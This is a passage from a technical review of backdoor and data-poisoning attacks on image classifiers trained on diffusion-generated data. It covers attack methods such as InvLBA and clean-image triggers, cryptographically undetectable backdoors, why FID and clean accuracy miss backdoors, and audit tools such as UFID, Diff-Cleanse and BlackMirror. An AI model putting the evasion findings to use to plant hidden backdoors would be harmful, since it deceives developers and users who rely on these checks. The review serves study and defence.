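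Image networks probably have plenty of spare capacity, because they have millions of adjustable weights and photographs are a very small part of all possible combinations of pixels. Manoj and Blum did not measure spare capacity in image networks, and their theorems assume that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training set. Spare capacity may depend on the settings the developer chooses. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that a model's complexity affects how well it learns a backdoor, and that some settings produced models that were accurate on clean data and resisted the poison.

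### Why networks learn the trigger quickly

Even if a network has room for a second rule, a backdoor works only if the network learns that rule during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine attacks and found that, for all of them, training loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. The stronger the attack, the faster the loss on poisoned images fell. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases, but with the *BadNets* attack, networks sometimes learned the poisoned images more slowly than the clean ones and still ended up with a high attack success rate (ASR).

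The network probably learns the backdoor quickly because the trigger is the same in every poisoned image. Each training image pushes the network's weights in some direction. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) approximates the combined push of N poisoned images as N times the push from the trigger, because the individual pushes all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the total would grow only with √N. For 100 equally strong pushes, the total would be 100 times a single push if they were aligned and about 10 times if they were random. Clean images fall somewhere in between, because pictures of the same class share features.

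Learning the trigger early also leaves the rest of training for ordinary images. With the usual loss function, an image's push on the score of its labelled class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. A network with ten classes starts by giving each a probability of about 0.1. Once it gives a poisoned image's target class a probability of 0.99, the push from that image has fallen from about 0.9 to 0.01, so the image hardly interferes with learning from the others.

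### What the theory guarantees for clean-label poison

Clean-label poison falls outside Manoj and Blum's framework, because the classifier never sees a triggered picture with a wrong label. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved separate limits for clean images and triggered ones. For clean images,

error on new images ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) · (error on the poisoned training set) + a term that shrinks as 1/√N

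Here α is the share of the target class's training images that contain the trigger, and N is the total number of training images. This limit holds with high probability for any trigger. The untouched images are still a random sample of ordinary images, so a classifier that fits them well should also do well on new ordinary images. When α is 20%, the multiplier is 4.5. As α approaches 100%, the multiplier grows without bound, because the classifier has fewer ordinary images of the target class to learn from. This fits Lu and colleagues' CLIP experiment, in which the training set contained no photographs and poisoning lowered accuracy by more than a point.

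The limit is loose, because with a multiplier of 4.5, an error of 1% on the training set would allow at least 4.5% on new images. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy usually fell only slightly. Marking 1% of CIFAR-10's training images lowered accuracy from 93% to 91%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 93%. Marking 2% left accuracy at 93%, and the ASR was 94%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. The target class makes up only 1% of that test set, so getting every one of its images wrong would have lowered accuracy by only one point, and most of the loss must have come from other classes.

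The limit for triggered images depends on three further quantities:

- ε is the probability that a clean classifier gives the correct class when the trigger is on a picture of the target class. It is small if the trigger makes the object hard to recognise.
- λ measures how far the trigger on other pictures differs from the trigger on the target class. It equals 1 if the trigger is always the same.
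- τ measures how much the classifier's learned response to the trigger changes with the picture underneath. It is small if the trigger has nearly the same effect on its own as on a picture.

Yu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the share of triggered images that the classifier does not assign to the target class is at most

λ · O((L + R)/α + √(ln(1/δ)/(Nα)) + ε + τ + (λ − 1)/λ)

L is the loss on the poisoned training set, R measures how flexible the network is, and δ accounts for the small chance that the limit fails. The O hides a constant factor, so the formula doesn't predict an ASR, but it does show what helps a classifier that learned the trigger from the target class respond to it in other pictures.

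### InvLBA and generated images

Xiang and colleagues used this theorem to explain why existing clean-label attacks often become weaker when the attacker adds the trigger to generated pictures. They argue that, of the quantities in the formula, only ε depends on whether the pictures are generated. They measured it as the average probability that a clean classifier gives the correct class after the trigger is added:

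| Dataset | Pixel trigger, photographs | Pixel trigger, generated images | InvLBA, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Pets | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Despite the name, a higher "adversarial perturbation sensitivity" means that the trigger disturbs the classifier less. On ImageNet-10, with the trigger present, the clean classifier recognised generated pictures more confidently than photographs. A classifier trained on generated pictures could therefore rely more on the object and less on the trigger.

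Their own attack, InvLBA, changes the compressed form of the picture inside Stable Diffusion instead of the finished pixels. They tested it on six small datasets, with four generated pictures for every photograph and a poisoning rate of 20% in the target class. The table compares it with the most successful of six older attacks on generated images. The last column shows the difference in accuracy on clean images between the classifier with InvLBA's backdoor and one without a backdoor.

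| Dataset | Best older attack, ASR | InvLBA, ASR | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (100 photographs per class) | 12.51% | 98.27% | 0.27 points |
| ImageNet-10 (100 per class) | 14.89% | 72.44% | 0.20 |
| CelebA (100 per class) | 75.20% | 97.56% | 0.44 |
| Caltech-101 | 5.54% | 53.15% | 0.67 |
| Cars | 4.64% | 39.91% | 0.43 |
| Pets | 11.15% | 69.12% | 1.46 |

InvLBA's attack success rate (ASR) averages 71.74%, while accuracy changes by only 0.58 points on average, ignoring direction. Xiang and colleagues report an average change of 0.03 points because gains and losses cancel in their figure. The comparison is appropriate because the clean classifiers trained on both photographs and clean generated images. When the attacker prepared the trigger with one type of network and the developer trained another, ASR ranged from 50.00% to 98.19%, and the accuracy difference reached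 3.70 points in one of nine cases.

People could not find the poisoned images by eye. Xiang and colleagues told 20 participants what triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five pictures, each with one poisoned picture. The participants chose the wrong picture 80.22% of the time, compared with 80% expected from random guessing.

The explanation given for the weakness of pixel triggers is less convincing than the InvLBA attack itself, because something other than sensitivity (ε) must also matter. On Pets, sensitivity rose by only 0.01 on generated images, yet the attack success rate (ASR) of Narcissus, an older attack, fell from 32.44% to 11.15%. On ImageNet-10, InvLBA's sensitivity of 0.38 was worse for the attacker than the 0.33 of pixel triggers on photographs, but its ASR was much higher than the 40.89% of the best pixel-trigger attack there.

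On CIFAR-10, no older attack had a success rate above 10.77% even on photographs, so using generated images could not weaken these attacks much. Narcissus and COMBAT worked much better through a generator in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which used far more data and marked a larger share of the target class. Pixel triggers can therefore work on generated images under other conditions.

Xiang and colleagues also adapt the limit for clean images and conclude that the error should approach zero as the dataset grows. But the original proof assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution. Generated images differ from photographs, so the measured accuracies are better evidence than this guarantee.

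### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that testing a classifier on many unusual inputs can fail completely to reveal a backdoor if the attacker builds the classifier. Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer.

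The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, because that would mean forging a signature. Any test set the user could assemble would therefore give the two classifiers the same accuracy. If a random string had a 2^−128 chance of being a valid signature, a billion random attempts would succeed with probability of about 3 × 10^−30. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

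This result concerns testers who can only query the classifier. Someone who reads its code or weights might notice the signature check. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues designed backdoors that would remain hidden even from someone with all the weights and training data. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proofs for these backdoors need stronger assumptions and do not cover the deep networks in the image experiments.

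The theorem also does not show that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. An attacker who supplies images cannot add a signature check to a classifier that the developer trains. The classifier instead learns to respond to a visible or faint pattern, and often to imperfect copies of it, so a tester who tries the right pattern will see the effect. Goldwasser and colleagues write that data-poisoning strategies would probably fail their strictest test, because poisoned examples leave statistical traces in a network's internal features.

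### When accuracy does fall

Some poisoning lowers accuracy on purpose. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, flipped labels in tables of personal and financial records, trained generators on them, and then trained classifiers on the generated records. They tested the classifiers on real records and averaged the results over three generators and three datasets:

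| Labels flipped | Change, logistic regression | Change, random forest | Change, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.32% | −4.69% | −2.87% |
| 30% | −2.05% | −9.38% | −4.34% |
| 50% | about −43% | −41.04% | −44.03% |

The attack had no trigger and was meant only to make the data worse, yet flipping 30% of the labels reduced the neural network's accuracy by less than 5%. With two classes and random flips, most labels are still right at 30%, so a classifier can learn the majority pattern. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and accuracy collapses. Many labels can therefore be wrong even when accuracy drops only modestly.

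Wrong labels lower measured accuracy more when they all go with a feature that is common in ordinary images. This happens in clean-image backdoors, where the attacker, for example a hired annotator, changes labels but not images. The trigger therefore has to be something that some of the images already contain, such as a certain background colour. If 10% of the training images have this feature and the attacker relabels them, about 10% of the test images will have it too, so q in the formula for measured accuracy is 10% instead of zero. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 90% would then lose about nine points if it followed the trigger every time.

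Xu, Yang and colleagues report results close to this estimate in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2026). Averaged over six image datasets, an earlier attack with a 10% poisoning rate lowered accuracy by 8.6 points and had an attack success rate of only 50.9%. A developer who knew roughly what accuracy to expect would probably have noticed the drop.

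Xu and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by choosing a rarer feature that was easier for the classifier to learn and had little to do with the image's class. With 0.5% of the training images poisoned, their attack had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 92.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, again close to the share of relabelled images. Lowering the poisoned share to 0.1% weakened the backdoor on some datasets. ASR was still 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 45.9% on CIFAR-100.

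As in *BadNets*, the average can hide a loss in one class. On photographs that each contain several objects, an earlier clean-image attack left an average precision of 91.8% over all classes but only 74.8% for the class whose labels the attacker had changed. With Xu and colleagues' attack, the figures were 93.9% and 93.5%, so the affected class did not stand out, but the attack success rate was lower, at 67.5% compared with 87.5%.

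## Why Fréchet Inception Distance barely moves

Clean accuracy misses a backdoor because the test images lack the trigger, but that doesn't explain why FID misses it. When a poisoned generator marks some of its ordinary output, the images a developer uses to compute FID include marked ones. In many of the experiments, the score still changed by less than a point, mostly because the marked images are a small share of the set.

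### A limit set by the share of altered pictures

If a poisoned generator produces the same pictures as a clean one except for a small share ε that it alters, each picture can be paired with its counterpart from the other generator. Let D be the average squared Euclidean distance between the Inception features of the two pictures in the altered pairs. The other pairs are identical and contribute zero, so the average over all pairs is εD.

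The Wasserstein distance connects this average to FID. It compares two distributions by matching their members as cheaply as possible. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, give the standard definition, which for squared distances is

W²(P, Q) = the smallest average of ||x − y||² over all ways of pairing x from P with y from Q

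Pairing each altered picture with its clean version is one of these ways, so W² is at most εD. In 1990 Gelbrich proved that the expression now used for FID never exceeds W², whatever the shape of the two distributions, as Wu (2026) recounts in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*. Together, the two steps give

FID(clean, poisoned) ≤ W² ≤ εD

The limit also covers dirty-label poison. If the poisoned generator draws a marked yield sign where the clean one would have drawn a stop sign, those two pictures form a pair, and D is larger because the object has changed too. A real poisoned generator's unmarked pictures also differ slightly from the clean generator's, so the limit becomes the average squared change over all pairs, marked or not.

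### An example with one class in ten

In Aiken and colleagues' one-to-one attack on CIFAR-10, the generator marked 28.5% of the pictures in one of the ten classes under DDPM, so ε is 0.0285. For the rest of this example, suppose the mark shifts the features of every marked picture by the same amount in the same direction, with D = 10, and the features of ordinary pictures have a variance of 1 in that direction.

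The mean of the whole set then moves by ε√D, and the first term of FID is the square of that:

ε²D = 0.0285² × 10 = 0.008

The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + ε(1 − ε)D, or 1.277, so the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.130. The second term is

(1.130 − 1)² = 0.017

The FID between the two generators is the sum, 0.025. The limit εD is 0.285, more than ten times as high. How close FID comes to the limit depends on how much ordinary pictures vary in the direction of the shift:

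| Variance of ordinary pictures | Mean term | Covariance term | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.198 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.277 | 0.285 |

FID therefore responds most to a mark that activates features that barely vary across ordinary pictures. For a mark that looks like normal variation, both terms are roughly proportional to ε², so halving the number of marked pictures cuts FID to about a quarter.

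The limit is far lower for the attack on CALISA that needed about 27 marked pictures in 40,000. There ε is about 0.0007, so even if D were ten times larger, at 100, the FID between the generators could be no more than 0.07. The classifier trained on those pictures had an attack success rate of 100%.

### Why the score can fall

A developer measures the distance from real photographs to generated pictures, which can change by more than the distance between the two generators. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) proves that the square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, including when the means and covariances come from finite samples. It follows that

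|√FID(real, poisoned) − √FID(real, clean)| ≤ √FID(clean, poisoned)

Poisoning can move a generator's output closer to the real photographs or further away, but the distance between them changes by no more than the size of the move. If the output starts ten units from the photographs and poisoning moves it by one unit, it ends up between nine and eleven units away.

Pan and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 5.868. If a poisoned version were at a distance of 0.025 from it, as in the example, the square roots would be 2.42 and 0.16, and the poisoned version's score could be anywhere from 5.13 to 6.66. The mean term shows what decides the direction. If the marks shift the generator's mean by s, that term becomes

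||μ_r − μ_g − s||² = ||μ_r − μ_g||² − 2 s·(μ_r − μ_g) + ||s||²

The middle part lowers the score when s points towards the real mean and raises it when s points away. It can change the score by as much as 0.8 only if s points almost directly towards or away from the real mean. With 2,048 features, two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. If the whole gap between the clean model and the photographs were in the means, the middle part would typically be about 0.01.

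FID fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons that Aiken and colleagues made with DDPM and DDIM. The largest fall was 1.79, for the all-to-one attack on CIFAR-10 under DDPM, where the generator marked 15.0% of the victim class. We can use the same inequality to check whether the marks alone could have caused this fall. Aiken and colleagues don't publish the clean generator's score, but if it was also 5.868, D would have to be at least 11 and the shift would have to point straight at the real data. For the same-class attack under DDIM, where FID rose by 3.16, D would have to be at least 33, although the only intended change was a small square. More likely, the unmarked pictures changed too, because the clean and poisoned generators were trained separately.

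### Pooled classes and features made for recognising objects

FID doesn't use labels, so a developer normally computes it on all classes together. In the example, this reduces the share of marked pictures from 28.5% to 2.85%. Under the same assumptions, the FID between the two generators for the affected class alone is 1.36, about 55 times the FID for all classes together.

The choice of features probably reduces D as well. Inception learned to classify photographs by the object they show, and its training didn't reward detecting details that don't help with that. Its last pooling layer averages each feature over an 8×8 grid of positions in the picture. If a small mark changed a feature at only one of the 64 positions, the average would change by 1/64 of that amount. The average usually changes by more than this, because each position draws on a large part of the picture, so one mark can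 affect several positions.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They measured an FID of 14.6 between images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. One direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object, accounted for 24.0% of it, and the generated images were simpler than the photographs. The next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%. One mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, and the other related to food.

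So large-scale content dominated the score in this comparison. But Lee and Kim planted no marks. Their figures describe how one ordinary generator differs from one set of photographs, and don't show how strongly Inception responds to a coloured square or a faint texture.

There is also evidence that FID can respond to fine detail. Wu notes that the resizing method and JPEG compression can change the score, and that in extreme cases extra degradation improves it. These changes affect every picture, so ε is 1, whereas a faint trigger in one class has both a small D and a small ε.

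Some published FID scores exclude the altered pictures. Pan and colleagues presented their scores as evidence about prompts for other classes, and studies of noise-triggered generators computed FID on ordinary noise. Here ε is practically zero, so only a side effect of the attack could have changed the score.

### Sampling error larger than the effect

Even two sets of images from the same source have an FID above zero. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed that the excess is approximately K/N, where N is the number of generated images and K depends on the generator.

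*What FID Hides* (Hao Chen, 2026) reports an FID of 24.3 between two sets of 2,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs and 1.99 between two sets of 25,000. The excess caused by finite sample size therefore shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images. Comparing generators at equal set sizes doesn't remove it, because the excess can also differ between generators. Chong and Forsyth trained two GANs of identical design and found that which one scored better depended on the number of images.

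The score also varies at random. Chong and Forsyth calculated FID 50 times for each of five GANs, using 50,000 new images each time, and found standard deviations between 0.041 and 0.058. A shift of 0.025 would be too small to distinguish from this variation. Retraining a generator from a different random seed would probably change the score more than drawing new images does, though Aiken and colleagues don't report by how much.

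A developer can remove most of the excess. Because it is proportional to 1/N, one can split N images into a set of N/3 and a set of 2N/3, and calculate

2 · FID(2N/3 images) − FID(N/3 images)

The excess is 3K/2N in the larger set and 3K/N in the smaller one, so it cancels. Chong and Forsyth fitted a line through scores at many set sizes, which works on the same principle. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, developed more accurate corrections and tested them on seven ImageNet generators. They treated a corrected estimate from 300,000 images as the true value. The table shows average errors with 50,000 images, for Inception and for two newer networks, DINOv2 and CLIP:

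| Features | Usual formula | Chong and Forsyth's correction | Relative Taylor Debiasing (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2 | 6.94 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The new correction takes less than two seconds to run, and Chen, Li and colleagues recommend it for sets of 50,000 images. For 10,000 images they recommend another of their methods, whose error of 0.14 matches that of Chong and Forsyth's correction with 50,000 images. These are large improvements for ranking generators, but an error of 0.08 is still about three times the FID of 0.025 between the generators in the example.

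### Criticism of FID since 2019

Chong and Forsyth concluded that no comparison based on the usual finite-sample score was reliable. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) used DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, and later studies, including the one by Chen, Li and colleagues, do the same. In 2024 Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a different distance, CMMD, which is based on CLIP. According to Lee and Kim, Jayasumana's group also found that stronger image distortions can lower FID.

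FID depends only on the mean and covariance of image features, so images can score well without looking realistic. In an extreme example, Hao Chen started from random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs.

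FID was still the dominant measure in late 2026, according to *CADMA* (2026). Recent work mostly recommends using other measures alongside it. *CADMA* advises measuring how realistic the images are separately from how much of the real data's variety they cover, because a single score doesn't show which has changed. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports CMMD and a Fréchet distance based on DINOv2 alongside FID, because Inception's features can disagree with human judgement. Wu considers FID most trustworthy when the feature network, image processing, number of samples and purpose of the comparison are carefully controlled.

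These critics want scores that correctly rank generators nobody has tampered with. A score could become much better at that and still fail to detect a mark that appears in 3% of the pictures.

### Would another score do better?

Per-class FID is the simplest alternative, and the example suggests it would increase the difference from 0.025 to 1.36. Those numbers are calculated from assumed features, though, and small sets would make the difference hard to see. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs per class, and going by Hao Chen's figures, two sets of that size would have an FID of about 10 even if they came from the same source. The figure may be lower for a single class, which is less varied than the whole collection. A generator also draws some classes better than others, so a high score for one class isn't suspicious in itself. A difference of 1.36 might be noticeable with a clean generator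 for comparison.

Per-class scores would help much less against the weakest successful poisoning. The CALISA generator marked only 2.7% of its victim class, which under the same assumptions gives an FID of about 0.02 for that class. Calculating FID from only 1,000 pictures per class could inflate the score by tens of points.

Kernel distances compare how similar pictures are within each set and between the sets. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) does this with Inception's features, and CMMD with CLIP's. They have the advantage that their usual estimates have no systematic excess in small sets. But pooling dilutes them too. If A is the distribution of the affected pictures before the alteration and A′ the distribution afterwards, then

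squared kernel distance(clean, poisoned) = ε² · squared kernel distance(A, A′)

This holds exactly for any kernel, provided the other pictures stay the same. With an ε of 0.0285, the distance over all classes is less than a thousandth of the distance between the altered pictures and their originals. For the affected class alone, it is about 8% of that distance. Changing the kernel without measuring each class separately would therefore not solve the main problem.

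KID can also miss differences between distributions, because it is zero, apart from sampling error, when their means, covariances and third-order moments match. In one of Hao Chen's tests, with 100 features and 100 samples, it detected a 5% to 25% reduction in the features' spread less than a quarter of the time.

She proposes a permutation test instead. The test pools the real and generated pictures, calculates a score from the similarities within each set, then repeatedly shuffles the pictures between the sets and recalculates the score. If hardly any shuffle scores as high as the original split, the two sets probably differ. In one trial, she compared real CIFAR-10 features with artificial ones that formed two clusters but had the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 samples, FID was 24.5, almost the same as the 24.3 between two sets of real features, while the permutation test detected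 the difference in all 20 repetitions.

The result is encouraging because a class in which some pictures carry a mark may also form two clusters, but whether the test would detect a backdoor is still conjecture. The test also detected differences from real photographs in two ordinary diffusion models, so a developer who applied it would probably get a positive result for every generator, clean or poisoned, and wouldn't learn which pictures to inspect.

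Another feature network could help by raising D, and work on video shows that the choice of network matters. Lee and Kim recount that the usual Fréchet distance for video barely changes when flicker is added, and that replacing its network with VideoMAE-v2 made it more sensitive. They traced the difference to the feature directions that contribute to the distance, where single-frame appearance outweighed flicker with the old network and the reverse was true with VideoMAE-v2.

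The evidence for marked still images is indirect. CLIP's features must capture some triggers, because Lu and colleagues planted working backdoors by training only a final layer on top of them. DINOv2 may not differ much from Inception in this respect. When Lee and Kim repeated their analysis of Stable Diffusion with DINOv2, the leading direction again concerned how simple the composition was, and it accounted for 14.0% of the distance. Even a larger change in the score has to stand out from the sampling error. In Chen, Li and colleagues' tests of the usual formula, that error was eleven times as large for DINOv2 as for Inception. The limit εD applies to every network, but D differs from one network to another.

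### When FID does react

FID rises noticeably when ε or D is large. If the generator in the example marked 28.5% of the images in every class instead of in just one class, the FID between the generators would be 1.36 for the whole set. If it shifted the features of every image in the same way, the mean term alone would be 10. A mark that leaks into other classes, or a general loss of image quality, is therefore much easier to detect with FID than a mark confined to one class.

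The clearest changes in FID fit this pattern. BadDiffusion's FID rose to 55 in one test with 90% poisoned data, and Stable Diffusion had an FID of 79 after Lu and colleagues' simple fine-tuning, although the backdoor hardly worked. TEMPO-Diffusion's FID rose with some samplers but not others, although the generator kept producing the mark.

Ordinary user settings can also raise FID. Lee and Kim found that stronger guidance and more sampling steps each worsened FID for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO, even though a model of human preferences rated the resulting pictures higher. Two thirds of the increase from additional steps was in the one direction associated with simple compositions. A developer who sees a higher FID than expected should first check whether the sampler, guidance weight and number of steps match those used for the published figure.

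## How to audit synthetic data for backdoors

An audit has to look for the trigger itself, because a trigger barely changes FID or accuracy on clean images. Inspecting the images by eye takes the fewest resources. Other tests need computing time, access to the generator's weights or a trusted set of real photographs, and most of them work against only some kinds of backdoor.

### How many pictures to inspect

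Suppose a generator puts a mark in a share r of its pictures of one class. If an inspector looks at n random pictures of that class, the chance that none of them has the mark is (1 − r)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one marked picture, this has to equal 0.05, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For small r, this is about 3/r. The developer doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the inspector has to look at n pictures of every class. The table applies the formula to four of Aiken and colleagues' generators, all with the DDPM sampler.

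| Generator | Marked share of the class | ASR of the classifier | Pictures needed per class | Pictures needed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5% | 90.56% | 9 | 90 |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% | 64.36% | 25 | 1,000 |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% | 98.50% | 47 | 2,021 |
| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% | 100.00% | 110 | 4,400 |

At two seconds per picture, checking 4,400 pictures takes about two and a half hours. Checking the whole CALISA training set of 40,000 would take about 22 hours, which seems reasonable for software that reads traffic signs in a car. Sampling at random from all classes would take about as long as going class by class, since 27 marked pictures in 40,000 is a rate of 0.07%, for which the formula gives 4,437 pictures. Sorting by class is still better because a yield sign is easier to notice on a page of stop signs.

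Auditors should inspect images from the training set rather than a newly generated batch, because the sampler and the guidance weight affect the trigger rate.

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every mark. If the inspector notices a mark only with probability d, then r · d replaces r. At a rate of 2.7% and a d of one half, the number of pictures needed per class rises from 110 to 221. For a faint trigger, d may be close to zero, and then no number of pictures is enough. Xiang and colleagues' participants did no better than chance even though they knew what triggers usually look like. A trigger that appears in every picture of a class, as in Lu and colleagues' attack, is also hard to notice, because the class contains no unmarked pictures for comparison. The inspector would have to compare whole classes with one another or with photographs.

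### Statistics for each class

A computer can look for patterns too faint or too rare for a person to notice. The simplest method is to average all the pictures of a class, pixel by pixel. If a fraction r of the pictures have a mark in the same place, and the mark changes a pixel's brightness by c, it changes that pixel's average by r · c. The average also varies by chance, with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the pixel's standard deviation and n is the number of pictures.

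Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, c is 0.5 and σ is 0.25. With 5,000 pictures and a trigger rate of 28.5%, the change is about 40 times the standard error, so the mark's outline would be obvious in the average picture. With 1,000 pictures and a rate of 2.7%, the change is only 1.7 times the standard error, and many unmarked pixels would vary by as much. Averaging would also miss a mark whose position varies from picture to picture.

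Frequency analysis suits patterns that cover the whole picture. It splits each picture into waves of different widths and directions. SIG, one of the triggers Lu and colleagues used, adds the same stripes to every picture, so their wave is always in the same position. Ordinary waves shift from picture to picture and mostly cancel when the pictures are averaged. If their positions are random, averaging 1,000 pictures shrinks them by a factor of about 32 and leaves the stripes at full strength. Ordinary waves cancel less well in a class such as traffic signs, where the object usually sits in the middle. The method would also be weak against COMBAT, which adapts its pattern to each picture. It is better to compare classes from the same generator than to treat an unusual spectrum alone as evidence of poison, because clean diffusion models also get fine detail slightly wrong.

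Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two older methods developed for tampered photographs, look for a separate group of pictures within a class. The developer first trains a classifier on the suspect data and records its internal features for every training picture. The spectral method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the pictures furthest along it. The clustering method splits each class into two groups and checks whether one is unusually small or clearly separate from the other.

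Both depend on how many pictures have the mark. If a share r of the pictures in a class have it, and it shifts their features by a squared distance D, it adds r(1 − r)D to the variance in the direction of the shift. The spectral method works best when this added variance exceeds the largest ordinary variance. For that, D has to be about five times the largest ordinary variance at a trigger rate of 28.5%, and about 38 times at 2.7%. A classifier may well react that strongly to the trigger if it has learned the backdoor, but probably won't otherwise.

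If every picture in the class is marked, r is 1 and the added variance is zero, so neither method has a separate group to find. Mixing in an equal number of photographs, as Lu and colleagues did, lowers r to one half. But the two groups would then be the generated pictures and the photographs, which differ even without an attacker.

### Looking for outputs that repeat

A developer who has the generator can test it directly. In *UFID*, Guan, Hu and colleagues designed a filter that needs no access to the generator's weights. They assume that a trigger makes the generator produce similar pictures even when the rest of the input changes.

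The filter makes several altered copies of each input, adding a little more noise if the input is random noise or appending unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" if it is a prompt. It generates a picture from each copy, measures the similarity of every pair of pictures, and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter flags the input as suspicious. The defender sets the threshold using a small number of clean inputs.

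Guan and colleagues used the same measure as Pan and colleagues, AUROC, and report 0.96 to 1.00 for attacks with the trigger in the noise and 0.81 to 0.96 for attacks on Stable Diffusion. Four altered copies of each input were enough, but filtering the inputs for 40,000 training pictures would still mean generating about 200,000 pictures.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does worse when the attacker's pictures are as varied as clean ones. They tested one attacker who deliberately mixed clean pictures into the target set, which weakened the filter but also made the backdoor less effective. But that attacker wanted the generator to reproduce one particular picture. Someone who wants to poison a classifier benefits from varied pictures and so doesn't face the same trade-off.

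*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) also relies on repetition, but it first searches for the trigger. It needs the generator's weights, and it adjusts a pattern in the starting noise until the generated pictures are as similar as possible. Clean generators can also fail this test because some noise patterns make them produce only black or random pixels, so the search penalises pictures whose pixel values are almost uniform or almost random. *Diff-Cleanse* then generates a batch with the pattern it found and flags the generator if at least half of the pictures are nearly identical.

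Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Detection accuracy was 97% to 100% for every type of attack, but fell to between 51% and 75% without the penalty for meaningless pictures. The older search method, ELIJAH, scored 100% on some groups of models but only 62% and 50% on two groups poisoned with a more general attack.

The researchers also repaired the generators by removing the 1% to 2% of internal channels that responded most to the recovered pattern. This raised FID by an average of 2.8 to 4.1 points, depending on the type of model, so a developer comparing the two versions by FID would have kept the backdoored one. The increase was larger than most of Aiken and colleagues' attacks caused.

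All of these models generated pictures without a prompt or class label. Jiang and colleagues excluded generators poisoned through prompts or training data, arguing that a defender can check the text encoder or the distribution of the generated pictures. This is optimistic, because the usual check on that distribution is FID, which a backdoored model can pass. Aiken and colleagues did not test either method, or any filter for abnormal starting noise, on TEMPO-Diffusion.

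### Comparing the picture with the prompt

The more recent *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks for a single repeated detail, whereas UFID checks for whole pictures that repeat. First, a language model lists the objects in the prompt. A second model, which can describe pictures, then lists the objects in the generated picture several times, and the method keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Any object found only in the prompt or only in the picture is suspicious.

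Many mismatches are harmless, such as a tree that the generator may add when the prompt mentions only a dog. The method therefore removes the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five new pictures and uses the second model to check whether the suspicious detail is still there. A harmless tree usually disappears, while the effect of a trigger word should remain. The method reports a backdoor only if the average confidence is above 0.999. Without this second step, it raised false alarms on 93% of clean prompts.

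Li and colleagues compared it with UFID on eight attacks against Stable Diffusion. Half of the prompts contained the trigger. The table shows some of the results:

| What the trigger does | Triggered prompts caught, UFID | False alarms, UFID | Triggered prompts caught, BlackMirror | False alarms, BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces an object (BadT2I) | 76.00% | 52.00% | 90.01% | 14.29% |
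| Replaces an object (EvilEdit) | 66.67% | 37.93% | 85.71% | 10.34% |
| Produces one fixed picture | 83.33% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 28.12% |
| Adds a patch | 84.00% | 60.00% | 96.00% | 16.00% |
| Average of all eight | 79.55% | 48.78% | 95.42% | 15.09% |

UFID did better than BlackMirror only at avoiding false alarms for backdoors that produce a fixed picture, which is the kind of output UFID assumes. The study's text reports a false alarm rate below 5% for BlackMirror on replaced objects, but its table lists 14.29% and 10.34% for two of the four attacks.

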